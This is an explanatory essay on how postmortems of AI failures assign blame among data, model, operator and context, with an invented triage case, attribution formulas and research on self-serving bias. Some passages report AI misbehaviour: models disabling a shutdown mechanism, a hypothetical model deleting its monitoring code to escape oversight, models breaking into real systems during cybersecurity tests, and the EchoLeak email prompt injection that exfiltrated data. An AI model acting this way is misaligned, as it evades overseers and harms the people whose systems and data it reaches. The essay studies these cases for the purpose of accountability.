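# Self-serving error attribution in postmortems of AI failures

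## What a review of an AI failure is, and where it can place the blame

A postmortem, or incident review, is a written account, made after a failure, of what happened, why, and what will change. Software companies write them after outages, hospitals write them after serious harm to a patient, and AI companies write them when a model does something it should not have done. The explanation of why the failure happened is called an attribution, because it assigns the outcome to one or more causes. The writer usually works for the organisation that built or ran the system, and so has more to lose from some explanations than from others. Self-serving attribution means taking more credit for success, or putting more blame for failure on outside causes, than the evidence supports. It is hard to establish whether companies do this when their AI systems fail, because outside causes often are to blame.

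### What goes into a postmortem, and who reads it

Reviews of AI failures take much of their form from software operations. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, defines a postmortem as a record of the incident, its impact, the steps people took to contain it, its root cause or causes, and the follow-up actions. Teams at Google agree beforehand on which events trigger one, such as any loss of data or a monitoring failure that left people to find the problem by hand. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether the analysis of the root cause goes deep enough.

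Hospitals use a similar method called root cause analysis, a structured search for the underlying causes of an adverse event. The Clinical Excellence Commission's *Root cause analysis toolkit*, from the public health system of New South Wales, reduces any review to what happened, why it happened, and what would prevent a repeat. Both fields favour blameless reviews, which look for conditions to fix and do not punish the individuals involved. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used almost the same three-part plan for its first public account of a group of 2026 incidents, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

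The company involved nearly always writes the first review, because it has the evidence. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) list what an investigator would need: logs of all the system's inputs and outputs, the exact model version, records of recent changes, and details of the tools the system could use. Developers and the firms that deploy their models hold most of this evidence, and according to the paper, developers "have poor incentives to share some of their findings externally".

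Public reviews are rare. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers and editors assemble mostly from news stories. The editors had tagged responses for 48 of them. The researchers read the tagged reports and found only five official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered. The tagging began only in 2023 and depends on press coverage, so the figure doesn't measure how many reviews companies write but don't publish.

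Engineers read a postmortem to learn what to fix, and customers read it to decide whether to keep buying. In a lawsuit, it can become evidence of who knew what. Regulators have also begun to require postmortems, on short deadlines. Under the EU AI Act's incident-reporting rule, published on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if someone has died and two if the incident has disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider also carries out the investigation. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For companies that have signed the EU's code of practice on general-purpose models, the Future of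 Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes a longer sequence, with a first report within 2 to 15 days, updates every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution. The required contents include a root cause analysis.

Deadlines are short, so a company often commits to a cause before it has had time to investigate. European law allows for this by accepting an incomplete first report, but some early explanations will still be wrong for reasons unrelated to self-interest.

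The design of the reporting form can also affect where the blame falls. Sidhu and colleagues compared reporting templates and found that the European Commission's starts with open questions ("What is the likely cause?"), while the OECD's offers ready-made categories: direct cause or contributing factor, overreliance, intentional misuse, human error, and failures of data, model or system. Ready-made categories narrow the choice of cause that an open question leaves entirely to the reporter, though three of the OECD's categories attribute the failure to people.

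### One missed patient, described four ways

In an invented case, a hospital's emergency department uses a triage assistant, a program that reads the nurse's intake note and proposes how urgently each patient needs a doctor. One night a woman of 58 comes in with jaw pain, nausea and a numb left arm. The assistant rates her as able to wait, and the nurse accepts the rating. Three hours later she collapses in the waiting room with a heart attack. The vendor that sold the assistant now has to explain the miss, and it could attribute the miss to any of four causes.

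The first is the **data**. The vendor trained the assistant on old triage records that included few women who had heart attacks without chest pain, and nurses had rated many of these women as low priority.

Or the vendor can blame the **model**, the trained system itself. The assistant relied on the words "no chest pain" and gave the jaw pain almost no weight.

The **operator** is whoever uses or supervises the system. Here that is the nurse, who clicked "accept" without rereading the note, although the vendor tells staff in its guidance to treat every rating as a suggestion.

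**Context** covers everything around them, including instructions, software, test set-up, staffing and contractors. One nurse was covering two desks that night. A contractor's software, which passed notes from the hospital's records to the assistant, cut long notes short, so the mention of the numb arm never reached the model.

All of this can be true of the same night. Each item is a contributing cause, a factor whose absence would have made the failure less likely or less severe. Each therefore rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observes that when an AI does something surprising, "it's rarely just one thing that caused it". So every review needs a stopping rule, stated or not, that determines when reviewers stop looking for earlier causes. A vendor that stops at the nurse's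 click will leave a very different impression from one that goes on to ask why a single click was enough.

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes differently. They group training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the code that links a model to its tools as "system factors". They call the task, the tools and the incoming information "contextual". Their third group is "cognitive errors", in which the AI agent fails to notice, understand, decide or act properly. Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the other two groups, so "the assistant misjudged her" is never a full explanation. Ezell and colleagues admit that the boundaries between the groups are unclear, and advise placing a factor wherever it best points to a fix. This is sensible advice for an engineer, but it also gives a writer with a stake in the answer a good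 deal of room to choose where to place the blame.

### A location is not a party at fault

A fault outside the model may still be the vendor's, because the vendor may have picked the records, designed the nurse's screen and hired the contractor as well as trained the model. A review can then describe a fault in any of these four places either as the result of the vendor's decision or as something that happened to the vendor.

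| Location | As the vendor's decision | As something that befell the vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Data | We trained on these records without checking how many such patients they held. | Hospital records under-represent these patients. |
| Model | We released a version that we had tested mainly on typical cases. | The model behaved unexpectedly. |
| Operator | We built a screen on which one click accepts a rating. | The nurse did not follow our guidance. |
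| Context | We hired the contractor and never tried the link with a long note. | A contractor's software cut the note short. |

Everything in the right-hand column is true, and an honest review of the triage case would mention both users and contractors. Counting how often a company's reviews mention them therefore reveals little about bias. Whether a review includes anything from the left-hand column is more informative. What counts as an outside cause depends on who is writing the review. In the hospital's own review, the vendor's model is the outside cause.

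### What can bend the account

An attribution shows self-serving bias, as defined above, only if it shifts blame away from the writer and does so further than the evidence supports. The writer need not be lying and may believe every word.

Two other distortions come from knowing the outcome. Hindsight bias is overestimating, after the fact, how foreseeable an outcome was. Jaw pain looks like an obvious warning to a reviewer who has read the cardiologist's report, but the nurse saw it as one line among dozens of notes. PagerDuty's *The Blameless Postmortem*, a guide for engineers from a company that sells incident-response software, adds that people often recall events in ways that flatter themselves, so hindsight and self-interest can combine. Outcome bias is judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what was known at the time. If trials had shown that nurses missed fewer urgent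 patients with the assistant than without it, the hospital was right to buy it, even though one patient later collapsed. An outside investigator with nothing to gain can fall for both biases and blame the vendor for something nobody could have foreseen.

Once a review of an AI failure has blamed the model, it still has to decide whether the failure was misalignment or a mistake. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, calls a harmful act misalignment if the model knew that the act went against what people wanted, and a mistake if it did not. The paper's example of a mistake is an agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The triage assistant probably made a mistake too. It would be a case of misalignment if training had rewarded short queues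 and the assistant had rated the woman as low priority while registering that she was in danger.

Shah and colleagues say in a footnote that they use "knew" very broadly, to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct and cases where training has convinced a model that some harmful action is good. Under this definition, behaviour that a company might describe in good faith as confusion can still count as misalignment.

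The label affects what the developer must do next. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such cases, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it will find a way round the filter, and the developer will need far more expensive measures. A finding of "mistake" therefore costs the developer less. The deletion alone doesn't show which finding is right, because the same behaviour fits many motives. Investigators look for further evidence in the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers. They also use resampling, which means running the model again from a chosen point in the recorded incident, often with one detail changed, and counting how often it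 behaves each way.

### When the outside cause is the right one

A company that blames something other than its model may be correct. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) sorted 150 incidents and placed only 31 under generation, the step where the model produces its answer. The rest lay in retrieving information (38), tools (29), the coordination of steps (28) and the connections between components (24). However, the study included only systems with at least two interacting components, which favours causes outside the model. It also included only incidents that already had a documented root cause analysis, so any bias in those analyses would carry over into the totals.

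Innocent explanations of alarming behaviour have also proved right fairly often. The warning-shot essay collects ten cases that looked sinister but, on closer study, had a benign cause. In one, models solving maths problems disabled the mechanism that would have shut them down, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour disappeared once the researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths. The ten cases were picked to make a point rather than sampled, and in three of them the benign explanation came from Anthropic's study of its own models. That is not a reason to reject those explanations, but it shows that the party with the most at stake is often also the one best placed to find the cause.

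In a real case close to the invented one, a hospital algorithm for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made far more errors than its developer had advertised. A spokesperson replied that customers "had the ability to tailor the sepsis model to their specific practice". Richards and colleagues class this as blame-shifting, and they may well be right. But the statement could be true, and customers' settings could even explain the errors. The wording of the reply is little help in deciding, because one would have to know how the algorithm performed on the settings the developer recommended.

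Bias in a review shows only when the review is compared with an outside standard, such as an independent account of the same events. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an incident in which its models had got into other organisations' systems. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day, so readers can compare the accounts. An outside account can be more or less independent, however. The summary in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) gives its main findings for July 7 to 13, the period that OpenAI had defined as in scope.

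An investigator could also replay the triage assistant's case, running the same model version a hundred times on the shortened note and a hundred times on the full one. If the model rates the woman urgent only when the note includes her numb arm, the contractor's software mattered a great deal. If it rates her low either way, the result counts against the vendor's favourite explanation. A replay works only if the evidence survives, which is why the EU rule requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

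Rerunning an incident can change a company's explanation of it. In July 2026 Anthropic described the break-ins by its models during cybersecurity tests as closer to operational failures, because someone had misconfigured the tests and the models seemed to think that their targets were simulated. In September, after rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had also reasoned with a bias and acted recklessly, and called this misalignment. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the misconfiguration was a real cause, but the first explanation was incomplete. Anthropic says its early analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. That may fully explain the change, and a correction alone is not evidence that the first explanation was self-serving.

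When nobody can rerun an incident, a pattern across many cases can still suggest bias. A vendor that blames the customer's settings for one failure may be right, but doing so ten times in a row while crediting its model with every success is suspicious. That suspicion is justified only if someone without the same stake can say how often settings are the cause. The best comparison would be between the vendor's reviews and the hospitals' reviews of the same failures. Each side could name a true contributing cause every time, but if each kept placing the main cause with the other, the evidence alone could hardly explain it.

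## How a review turns a chain of events into a list of causes

The vendor and the hospital in the triage case could work from the same logs, get every fact right and still publish different lists of causes. To write a review, someone collects evidence, arranges it in a timeline, asks which events would have changed the outcome had they gone differently, decides when to stop looking, ranks the findings and recommends fixes. At each step, the evidence limits what they can honestly write but rarely leaves only one option.

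### Evidence and timeline

Reviewers find causes only in the records they ask for. If the vendor pulls the assistant's ratings for that night, it will see that the nurse accepted a low rating. It will learn that the contractor's software cut the note short only if someone compares what the nurse typed with what the model received, and that one nurse was covering two desks only if someone asks the hospital for its rota. A reviewer with a 15-day deadline may skip either check without meaning to hide anything.

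The information reviewers ask for depends on what they already believe about accidents. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident investigation manuals for their assumptions about how accidents happen and which factors matter. The manuals generally directed attention to people, technology, organisation and information. As the paper's title suggests, the causes an investigation finds reflect such assumptions. A vendor whose template has a field for "user action" but none for "screen design" will collect user actions, even if the person filling it in is honest.

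Reviewers have to choose where a timeline begins. The vendor could start it when the nurse opened the note, while the hospital could start it two years earlier, when the vendor chose its training records. A timeline is also more likely to include events than standing conditions such as short staffing, because events such as clicks have time stamps.

Whose actions fill the timeline also matters. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain things, describes experiments by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky in which people read about a fatal car accident and imagined how it might have gone differently. When the story focused on the teenage driver rather than the victim, they more often changed something the driver had done. A timeline made up of the nurse's actions similarly encourages readers to imagine a more careful nurse.

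### What would have changed the outcome, and where to stop

Any serious incident depends on more events than a reviewer could test one by one. People therefore take shortcuts, and according to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, they mostly consider what would have happened without events that were abnormal, intentional, recent or within someone's control.

A writer who imagines an event away also has to decide what would have happened instead. A writer who claims "Had the nurse followed our guidance, she would have caught the error" is assuming that a nurse with two desks to cover would have reread the note and then disagreed with the assistant. It would be fairer to ask how often nurses who reread a note on a busy night correct a wrong rating. If they do so one time in five, the click mattered much less than the sentence implies.

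Every answer to "why?" raises another "why?", so the search for causes has no natural end. *Prerequisites for learning from accident investigations* (Cedergren and Petersen, 2011) cites three stopping rules that the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described in 1990. Investigators stop when the information runs out, when they reach an abnormal but familiar event that seems a reasonable explanation, or when they find something they can fix.

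These rules are sensible, but a writer with a stake in the answer can use any of them to reach the one they prefer. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days determines in advance where the information will run out. The nurse's click is a familiar explanation, so a review can end there and sound complete. Stopping at a cure may count against the vendor, because its engineers can retrain a model more easily than they can change a hospital's staffing. But the vendor can also stop at "remind staff to check every rating", which requires almost nothing from the vendor.

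Investigators with nothing to gain also stop tracing causes early. Cedergren and Petersen studied 35 railway accident reports that the independent investigation boards of three Scandinavian countries issued in 2008 and 2009. The boards investigate to prevent a recurrence and don't assign blame. The researchers classified every sentence that described a cause. Depending on the country, 68% to 78% of the causes concerned equipment, physical processes or the actions of people on the spot, 19% to 27% concerned company organisation and management, and 3% to 5% concerned regulators and government.

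Two of the boards used formal investigation methods and the third used none, yet the proportions barely differed. Cedergren and Petersen attribute the pattern to expertise, since most of the investigators had technical or operational backgrounds, for instance as train drivers or maintenance staff. They interviewed only two people at each board, so this explanation is less certain than the counts. Even so, if an AI company's review focuses on causes close to the failure, that alone is not evidence of self-interest. The lists varied far more in length than in make-up, with a median of 78 causes per report at one board and six at another.

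### Why one cause stands out

Much of the philosophy of causation does not rank causes. In *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, Bebb and Beebee describe an "egalitarian" concept on which everything an effect depended on is equally a cause. On this concept, the author clicking "send" and electricity reaching the laptop are equally causes of an email going out.

In practice people do rank causes, which psychologists call causal selection. People say that lightning caused a forest fire and leave out the oxygen, although they know the fire needed both. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019) measured this with a game of chance. They told 999 people about Joe, who wins a dollar only if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. He draws both and wins.

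The win depended equally on the two balls, but people rated the green ball as more of a cause when green balls were rarer in its box. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average rating was only 0.27 when the box held nothing but green balls. People also rated the green ball as less of a cause when blue balls were rarer in the other box. A second group of 1,013 people judged a version in which either ball was enough to win, and they rated the green ball as less of a cause when green balls were rarer.

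An event can stand out because it broke a rule as well as because it was rare. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, describe normality as a mixture of how expected an event was and how closely it followed moral or conventional rules. In an example from *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), people judge a professor and an administrative assistant differently as causes of the same outcome, apparently because only the professor broke a norm. *MoCa* (2023), which compares the causal judgements of people and language models, adds that people tend to pick actions over omissions, later events over earlier ones, and malfunctioning machines over those that work properly.

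Most of these tendencies would lead a reviewer to pick the nurse as the cause. Her click was an action, it came late, and it went against the vendor's guidance. The vendor's failure to test the link with a long note was an omission from months before and perhaps broke no written rule. The model's neglect of jaw pain was there every night, like the oxygen, so a reviewer is less likely to pick it out too. A reviewer could therefore name the nurse without any motive to do so, even before considering whether people judge a human and an AI alike in the same causal position.

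Someone has to decide what counts as normal, however, and here the vendor wrote the rule that the nurse broke. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) points out that contract law takes its norms from what the parties agreed to do. The paper's formal theory ranks possible situations by how normal they are, and a modeller can make any causal claim false in the model by choosing a suitable ranking. Research on what people treat as normal narrows the choice but does not remove it. If nurses accept ratings with one click on most shifts, the click was statistically normal, and the vendor's reliance on guidance that nurses usually did not follow stands out instead.

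### Two flaws and one failure

Numbers can make a ranking look more objective than it is. Suppose the triage assistant has a model flaw, its neglect of jaw pain, and the contractor's software adds a context flaw by cutting long notes short. The invented figures below give the risk of a dangerous miss for patients like this woman.

| Flaws present | Risk of failure |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Model flaw only | 1% |
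| Context flaw only | 4% |
| Both | 50% |

Repairing the model would lower the risk from 50% to 4%, a drop of 46 percentage points, or 92%. Repairing the link would lower it from 50% to 1%, a drop of 49 points, or 98%. The hospital can write that the risk would have been 92% lower without the model flaw, the vendor can reply that it would have been 98% lower without the cut note, and both can be truthful. The two figures add up to 190% because 45 of the 50 points arise only when the flaws occur together, and each side attributes all 45 to the other's flaw.

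The vendor could truthfully make an even more flattering claim, that its model's flaw alone causes a failure only one time in a hundred. The model flaw accounts for 1 percentage point of the failure rate if one adds it before the context flaw, but 46 points if one adds it after.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, takes the average over all possible orders. For a contributor i among n contributors, who together make up the set N, it is

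φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every group S that does not include i, |S| is the number of contributors in the group, and v(S) is the risk when only the flaws in S are present. With two flaws there are two orders, each with a weight of one half:

- Model flaw: ½ × (1 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 4) = 23.5 points
- Context flaw: ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (50 − 1) = 26.5 points

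The shares add up to 50, and neither party can enlarge the other's share by choosing a convenient order. But giving the orders equal weight, which splits the 45 shared points evenly, is itself a convention. Dividing all 50 points in proportion to what each flaw does alone, 1 to 4, would instead give the model 10 points and the context 40.

The result also depends on how many items the writer lists. Suppose the context flaw has two parts, the contractor's limit on the length of notes and the hospital form that produced notes over that limit, and neither does any harm without the other. If the vendor lists them separately, the formula divides the points among three contributors. Each part of the context flaw gets 17 points, and the model's share falls from 23.5 to 16, although the events of the night are the same. The hospital could likewise split the model flaw into two parts that each need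 the other, which would cut the context's share to 19. A typical report can list six causes at one railway board and 78 at a comparable one, so writers have plenty of room to shift the shares this way.

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern's degree of responsibility equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the cause in question. The degrees don't have to add up to a fixed total. If repairing either flaw would have saved the patient, k is 0 for both flaws and each has a degree of 1. If either flaw alone would have been enough to harm her, one must be repaired before the outcome depends on the other, so k is 1 and each has a degree of ½. The Shapley value would assign each flaw half in both cases, so it would not distinguish them. But Chockler and Halpern's measure requires a definite answer about what would have happened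 that night, and the table gives only risks.

*Causal superseding* cites several experiments as evidence that people do not generally treat causal responsibility as zero-sum, so judging one party more responsible need not mean judging another less so. A review can therefore say that the vendor and the contractor were each fully necessary to the failure.

It can also name the combination as the cause. In two experiments, Konuk and colleagues found that people assess "A and B" as a separate candidate, and don't simply blend their ratings of A and B to rate the pair. In the triage case, "the model's neglect of jaw pain together with a shortened note" explains 45 of the 50 points better than either part alone. A company would inform readers most by publishing the whole table of four risks, which investigators can sometimes estimate by replaying an incident with each flaw removed. Readers could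 then calculate any of these shares themselves.

### From causes to fixes

In the ideal investigation, people find the causes and then fix them. *What you find is not always what you fix* (Lundberg et al., 2010) notes that earlier research had identified cognitive and political biases that lead investigators away from this ideal, and it looks for other factors that shape the recommendations.

Some reasons for departing from it are good. If the contractor can repair the link in a day and the vendor needs three months to retrain the model, the link should come first, and the risk in the example drops to 1% within a day. That order doesn't show which flaw was more to blame, but readers can easily think it does, because they tend to take the fix as a sign of the cause. A vendor that repairs the link and closes the review also leaves the model flaw in place at every other hospital that uses the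 assistant, where other software may be cutting notes short.

### Three schemes for sorting the causes of AI failures

When a review uses a published classification scheme, the scheme's designers make some of these choices instead of the person writing the review. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) proposed an early scheme in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, where "open source" means publicly known. They wanted to infer technical causes for incidents in the AI Incident Database, although outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. Annotators begin with the system's goal, which news reports nearly always reveal. They look up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal, work out what technology the system probably used, and from that infer what probably went wrong.

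In a first batch of 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical causes to each one. They marked about half of all their labels, including those for goals and technology, as "potential" and the rest as "known". The markings make the uncertainty clear, but a wrong guess about one translation system can still spread to the next because earlier labels guide later ones. The scheme also covers only technical causes. It has a category for the triage assistant's skewed training records, "distributional bias", but none for the nurse's two desks. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

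Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and one failure can appear under several of these headings. They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant, 365 Copilot, that let an attacker extract confidential data with a malicious email. The system factors include the software around the model, which neither filtered the input nor caught the harmful output. The contextual factor was the attacker's request, which sat in an inbox that Copilot could read. The cognitive error is less certain, because Copilot may have failed to tell the attacker's commands from the user's, or it may have recognised them and complied anyway. The first would roughly be a mistake and the second misalignment, and Ezell and colleagues say that investigators would need the activity logs and the model's reasoning to tell which occurred.

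Their scheme suits a full investigation better than Pittaras and McGregor's does because it ties each possible cause to the records that could confirm it. It doesn't settle who is responsible for the cause. The unclear boundaries between its categories also affect the triage case, where the contractor's link is a system factor because it is code that feeds the model, but the words missing from the note are a contextual factor.

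In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) go further and assign failures to people. They studied news reports of 214 workplace incidents in which AI systems had carried out tasks such as legal research or analysing staff records. The incidents involved 482 task occurrences, counting a task once for each incident it appeared in. For each occurrence, a language model judged from the reports whether the AI had shown a trait that surveyed workers did not want for that task, and whether the incident would still have happened without that trait. The model judged that an unwanted trait had been necessary for the incident in 378 of the 482 occurrences.

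De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues call these cases "misaligned", meaning only that the AI did not suit the workers' needs. The most common mismatch, in 58.8% of the misaligned occurrences, was an AI that was "basic" when workers wanted it "precise". The researchers' instructions to the language model described a basic AI as fast and simple even if less perfect. Almost any error could fit that description, so the wording may account for much of the total of 378.

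To decide who was responsible, the researchers compared the unwanted traits with the preferences of developers in the same survey. If lawyers want a research tool to be practical, developers prefer it to be imaginative, and the tool invents a court case, the researchers attribute the failure to developers. If both groups wanted a practical tool, the researchers attribute the failure to other causes. When several traits went wrong, they attribute the failure to developers if developers sided against workers on even one of them. By this rule, they attributed 74% of the misaligned occurrences to developers.

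The survey covered 197 developers in the United States, who may not have built any of the systems that failed. Their preferences are weak evidence of what someone else deliberately designed. Oddly, developers who wanted the right thing but released something else also escape blame under the rule. Applying other rules to the same incidents gives very different figures.

| Rule | Share attributed to developers |
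|---|---|
| One unwanted trait that surveyed developers preferred, as the paper reports it | 73.6% |
| The same rule, using the paper's own counts (293 of 378) | 77.5% |
| The same rule, as a share of all 482 task occurrences | 60.8% |
| Surveyed developers must have preferred every unwanted trait | At most 77.5% |
| Developers answer for any unwanted trait in a system they release | 100% of the 378 |
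| Employers answer for choosing a system that did not suit the task | 0% |

The last two rules are crude, but a hospital's lawyer and a vendor's lawyer could each defend one of them. A better rule would depend on what the people who built the particular system knew and chose. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind for Amazon's Flex programme, which used software to manage delivery drivers and, with little human involvement, to dismiss them. An engineer described the programme as a success inside the company "whose benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". That remark is better evidence about a design decision than a survey of other developers, but news reports seldom include such remarks, and a company writing its own review would have to choose to include them.

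## Evidence that people and companies blame outside causes for their own failures

Psychologists call it the self-serving bias when people credit themselves for success and blame circumstances for failure. The pattern can arise with or without a self-serving motive, and since the 1970s psychologists have had difficulty telling which is the case. A company's review of its own failure presents much the same difficulty, because the company may leave out a damaging remark on purpose or because nobody thought to ask for it.

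### Why people explain success and failure differently

In a typical experiment, volunteers take a test, and the experimenter tells a random half that they did well and the rest that they did badly, regardless of their answers. Everyone then rates how much their result was due to internal causes, such as ability and effort, and how much to external ones, such as an unfair test or bad luck. Because the feedback was random, the two groups should be about equal in ability and effort. If the people told they did badly give ability less weight as a cause and blame the test more, the feedback must have produced the difference.

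The pattern also appears outside the laboratory. *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias* (Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny, 2008) gives the example of drivers, who blame accidents on the weather or other drivers but credit narrow escapes to their own alertness.

In 1975 the psychologists Miller and Ross reviewed the early experiments and questioned whether a motive was needed to explain the results. They found some support for the claim that people take extra credit for success, but very little for the claim that they deny blame for failure. They also pointed out that people generally expect their efforts to succeed, so they attribute an expected success to those efforts but look for something that got in the way when they fail.

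A small calculation shows how far expectations alone can go. Suppose a student passes nine in ten well-made tests. She also knows that one test in ten is badly made, and that she passes only one in ten of those. If she fails, the chance that the test was a bad one is

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

If she passes, the chance is

0.1 × 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1%

She is right to suspect the test far more after a failure than after a success, even if she has no wish to flatter herself. Random feedback doesn't remove the problem, because she doesn't know that it is random. Similarly, if the engineers who built the triage assistant have watched it rate thousands of patients correctly, they have an honest reason to suspect that something unusual happened on the night it missed one.

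People's expectations of success seem to affect how strongly they show the self-serving bias. In several early studies, men showed the bias more than women, often on tasks such as darts, at which the men probably expected to do better. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, the women showed more of it.

Other results are hard to explain without a motive. In a 1976 experiment that Shepperd and colleagues describe, people explained their test scores in a more self-serving way when they believed the test was well established than when they believed it was new and unproven. Someone weighing only the evidence should find a well-established test harder to blame. But a bad score on such a test also threatens a person's self-respect more, and that threat appears to have had the larger effect.

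Shepperd and colleagues conclude that motives and expectations work together. People need some evidence to believe something, but a motive can affect how much they ask for. They tend to ask "Can I believe this?" about a welcome conclusion and accept it with adequate support, but ask "Must I believe this?" about an unwelcome one and accept it only when the evidence leaves them no choice. They often do this sincerely and probably without noticing.

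This could easily happen in a review. The vendor's engineers ask whether they can believe that the contractor's software caused the miss, find one shortened note, and stop. When they turn to their own model, they ask for a replay, then a second replay on the version that was running that night, then more patients like this one. Each request is reasonable, and the review is biased only because the engineers never asked for the same evidence about the contractor.

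### How large the effect is

Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, combined 266 studies, which yielded 503 estimates. They measured how much more people attributed good events than bad ones to internal, lasting and wide-ranging causes. The average difference was 0.96 standard deviations (d = 0.96), which psychologists count as a large effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical score for a good event is higher than about 83% of the scores for bad events. The effect appeared in nearly all the samples, though its size varied a good deal.

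| Sample | Average d |
|---|---|
| United States | 1.05 |
| Western | 0.70 |
| Asian | 0.30 |
| Community samples | 1.08 |
| People without a psychological disorder | 1.28 |
| People with a psychological disorder | 0.48 |
| People with depression | 0.21 |

These differences don't settle the argument about motive. People with depression may be less successful at protecting their self-esteem, or they may expect to fail and so see nothing unusual to explain when they do.

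Shepperd and colleagues cite research in which people from Eastern cultures appeared more inclined to favour their group, crediting its successes to the group itself and its failures to outside circumstances. A postmortem is usually written by a group about itself, so the low figure for Asian samples also doesn't show that companies in Asia write more candid reviews.

Another meta-analysis, *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias* (Campbell and Sedikides, 1999), found that people show more of the bias when a result threatens their view of themselves. A model that harms someone presumably threatens its builders' view of themselves more than a bad test score threatens a volunteer's. But unlike a volunteer, the builders have lawyers and senior engineers who read the explanation before it goes out, and it isn't obvious whether those readers would reduce the bias or add to it.

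### What companies tell their shareholders

Companies were explaining their results in public long before they had AI failures to explain. Most of the research on these explanations uses the letter to shareholders, the part of an annual report in which executives explain the year's results. Researchers mark every sentence in each letter that gives a reason for a result, then record whether the result was good or bad and whether the reason was inside or outside the company.

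Bettman and Weitz (1983) and Staw, McKechnie and Puffer (1983) both found the self-serving pattern. *The Justification of Organizational Performance in Annual Report Narratives* (Frinhani Tessarolo, Sanches Pagliarussi and Mattos da Luz, 2010) describes how Bettman and Weitz tried to find its cause. A company with poor results has many plausible outside causes to point to in a bad year for the economy and few in a good year, so executives who are only reporting what they see should blame the economy less in a good year. Bettman and Weitz found that explanations of bad results fitted this account, but that explanations of good results looked more like self-promotion.

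*Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports* (Tsang, 2002) repeated the study with 208 reports from Singapore, taken from a bad year (1985) and a good one (1994). It found the same self-serving pattern, but this time the data strongly favoured the explanation that does not involve a motive.

Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues compared letters from 49 Brazilian companies in 2002, a bad year, and 2003, a good one, and their result differed from Tsang's. Companies that had done well overall blamed outside conditions for their setbacks about as often in both years. If the letters had only reflected events, these companies should have blamed outside conditions less often in 2003. The sample is small, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result is not strong enough to overturn Tsang's.

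Habit may explain some of this. Frinhani Tessarolo and colleagues cite work by Walter Aerts, an accounting researcher, who followed companies over time and found that their explanations changed little from year to year. A company that reuses last year's wording will keep blaming the economy after the economy has recovered, even if no one means to mislead. Postmortem templates could have a similar effect.

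Aerts also found that companies tended to explain bad results in technical accounting terms and good results in terms of plain cause and effect. Clatworthy and Jones found that companies mostly avoided naming a specific cause for bad news. The triage vendor could do the same by writing that "a length limit truncated the input", which is accurate but leaves out who set the limit and who failed to test it. A researcher who counted only explicit blame would miss that sentence.

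### Putting a number on the asymmetry

Suppose a researcher collects 80 explanations an AI company gave for its results, 40 for successes and 40 for failures, and sorts them by where the company put the cause.

| | Internal cause | External cause |
|---|---|---|
| 40 successes | 34 | 6 |
| 40 failures | 12 | 28 |

The company credited itself with 85% of its successes and took the blame for 30% of its failures. An odds ratio combines the two figures into one. The odds of an internal explanation are 34 to 6, or about 5.7, for a success, and 12 to 28, or about 0.43, for a failure. Dividing the first figure by the second gives

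(34/6) / (12/28) ≈ 13

A company that explained its successes and failures in the same way would have an odds ratio of 1. The ratio doesn't depend on how many successes and failures the researcher collected, as long as each set is representative. With only 80 explanations, though, the estimate is not very precise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 40. Even that interval assumes that the explanations are independent, which is doubtful when the same few people wrote them all.

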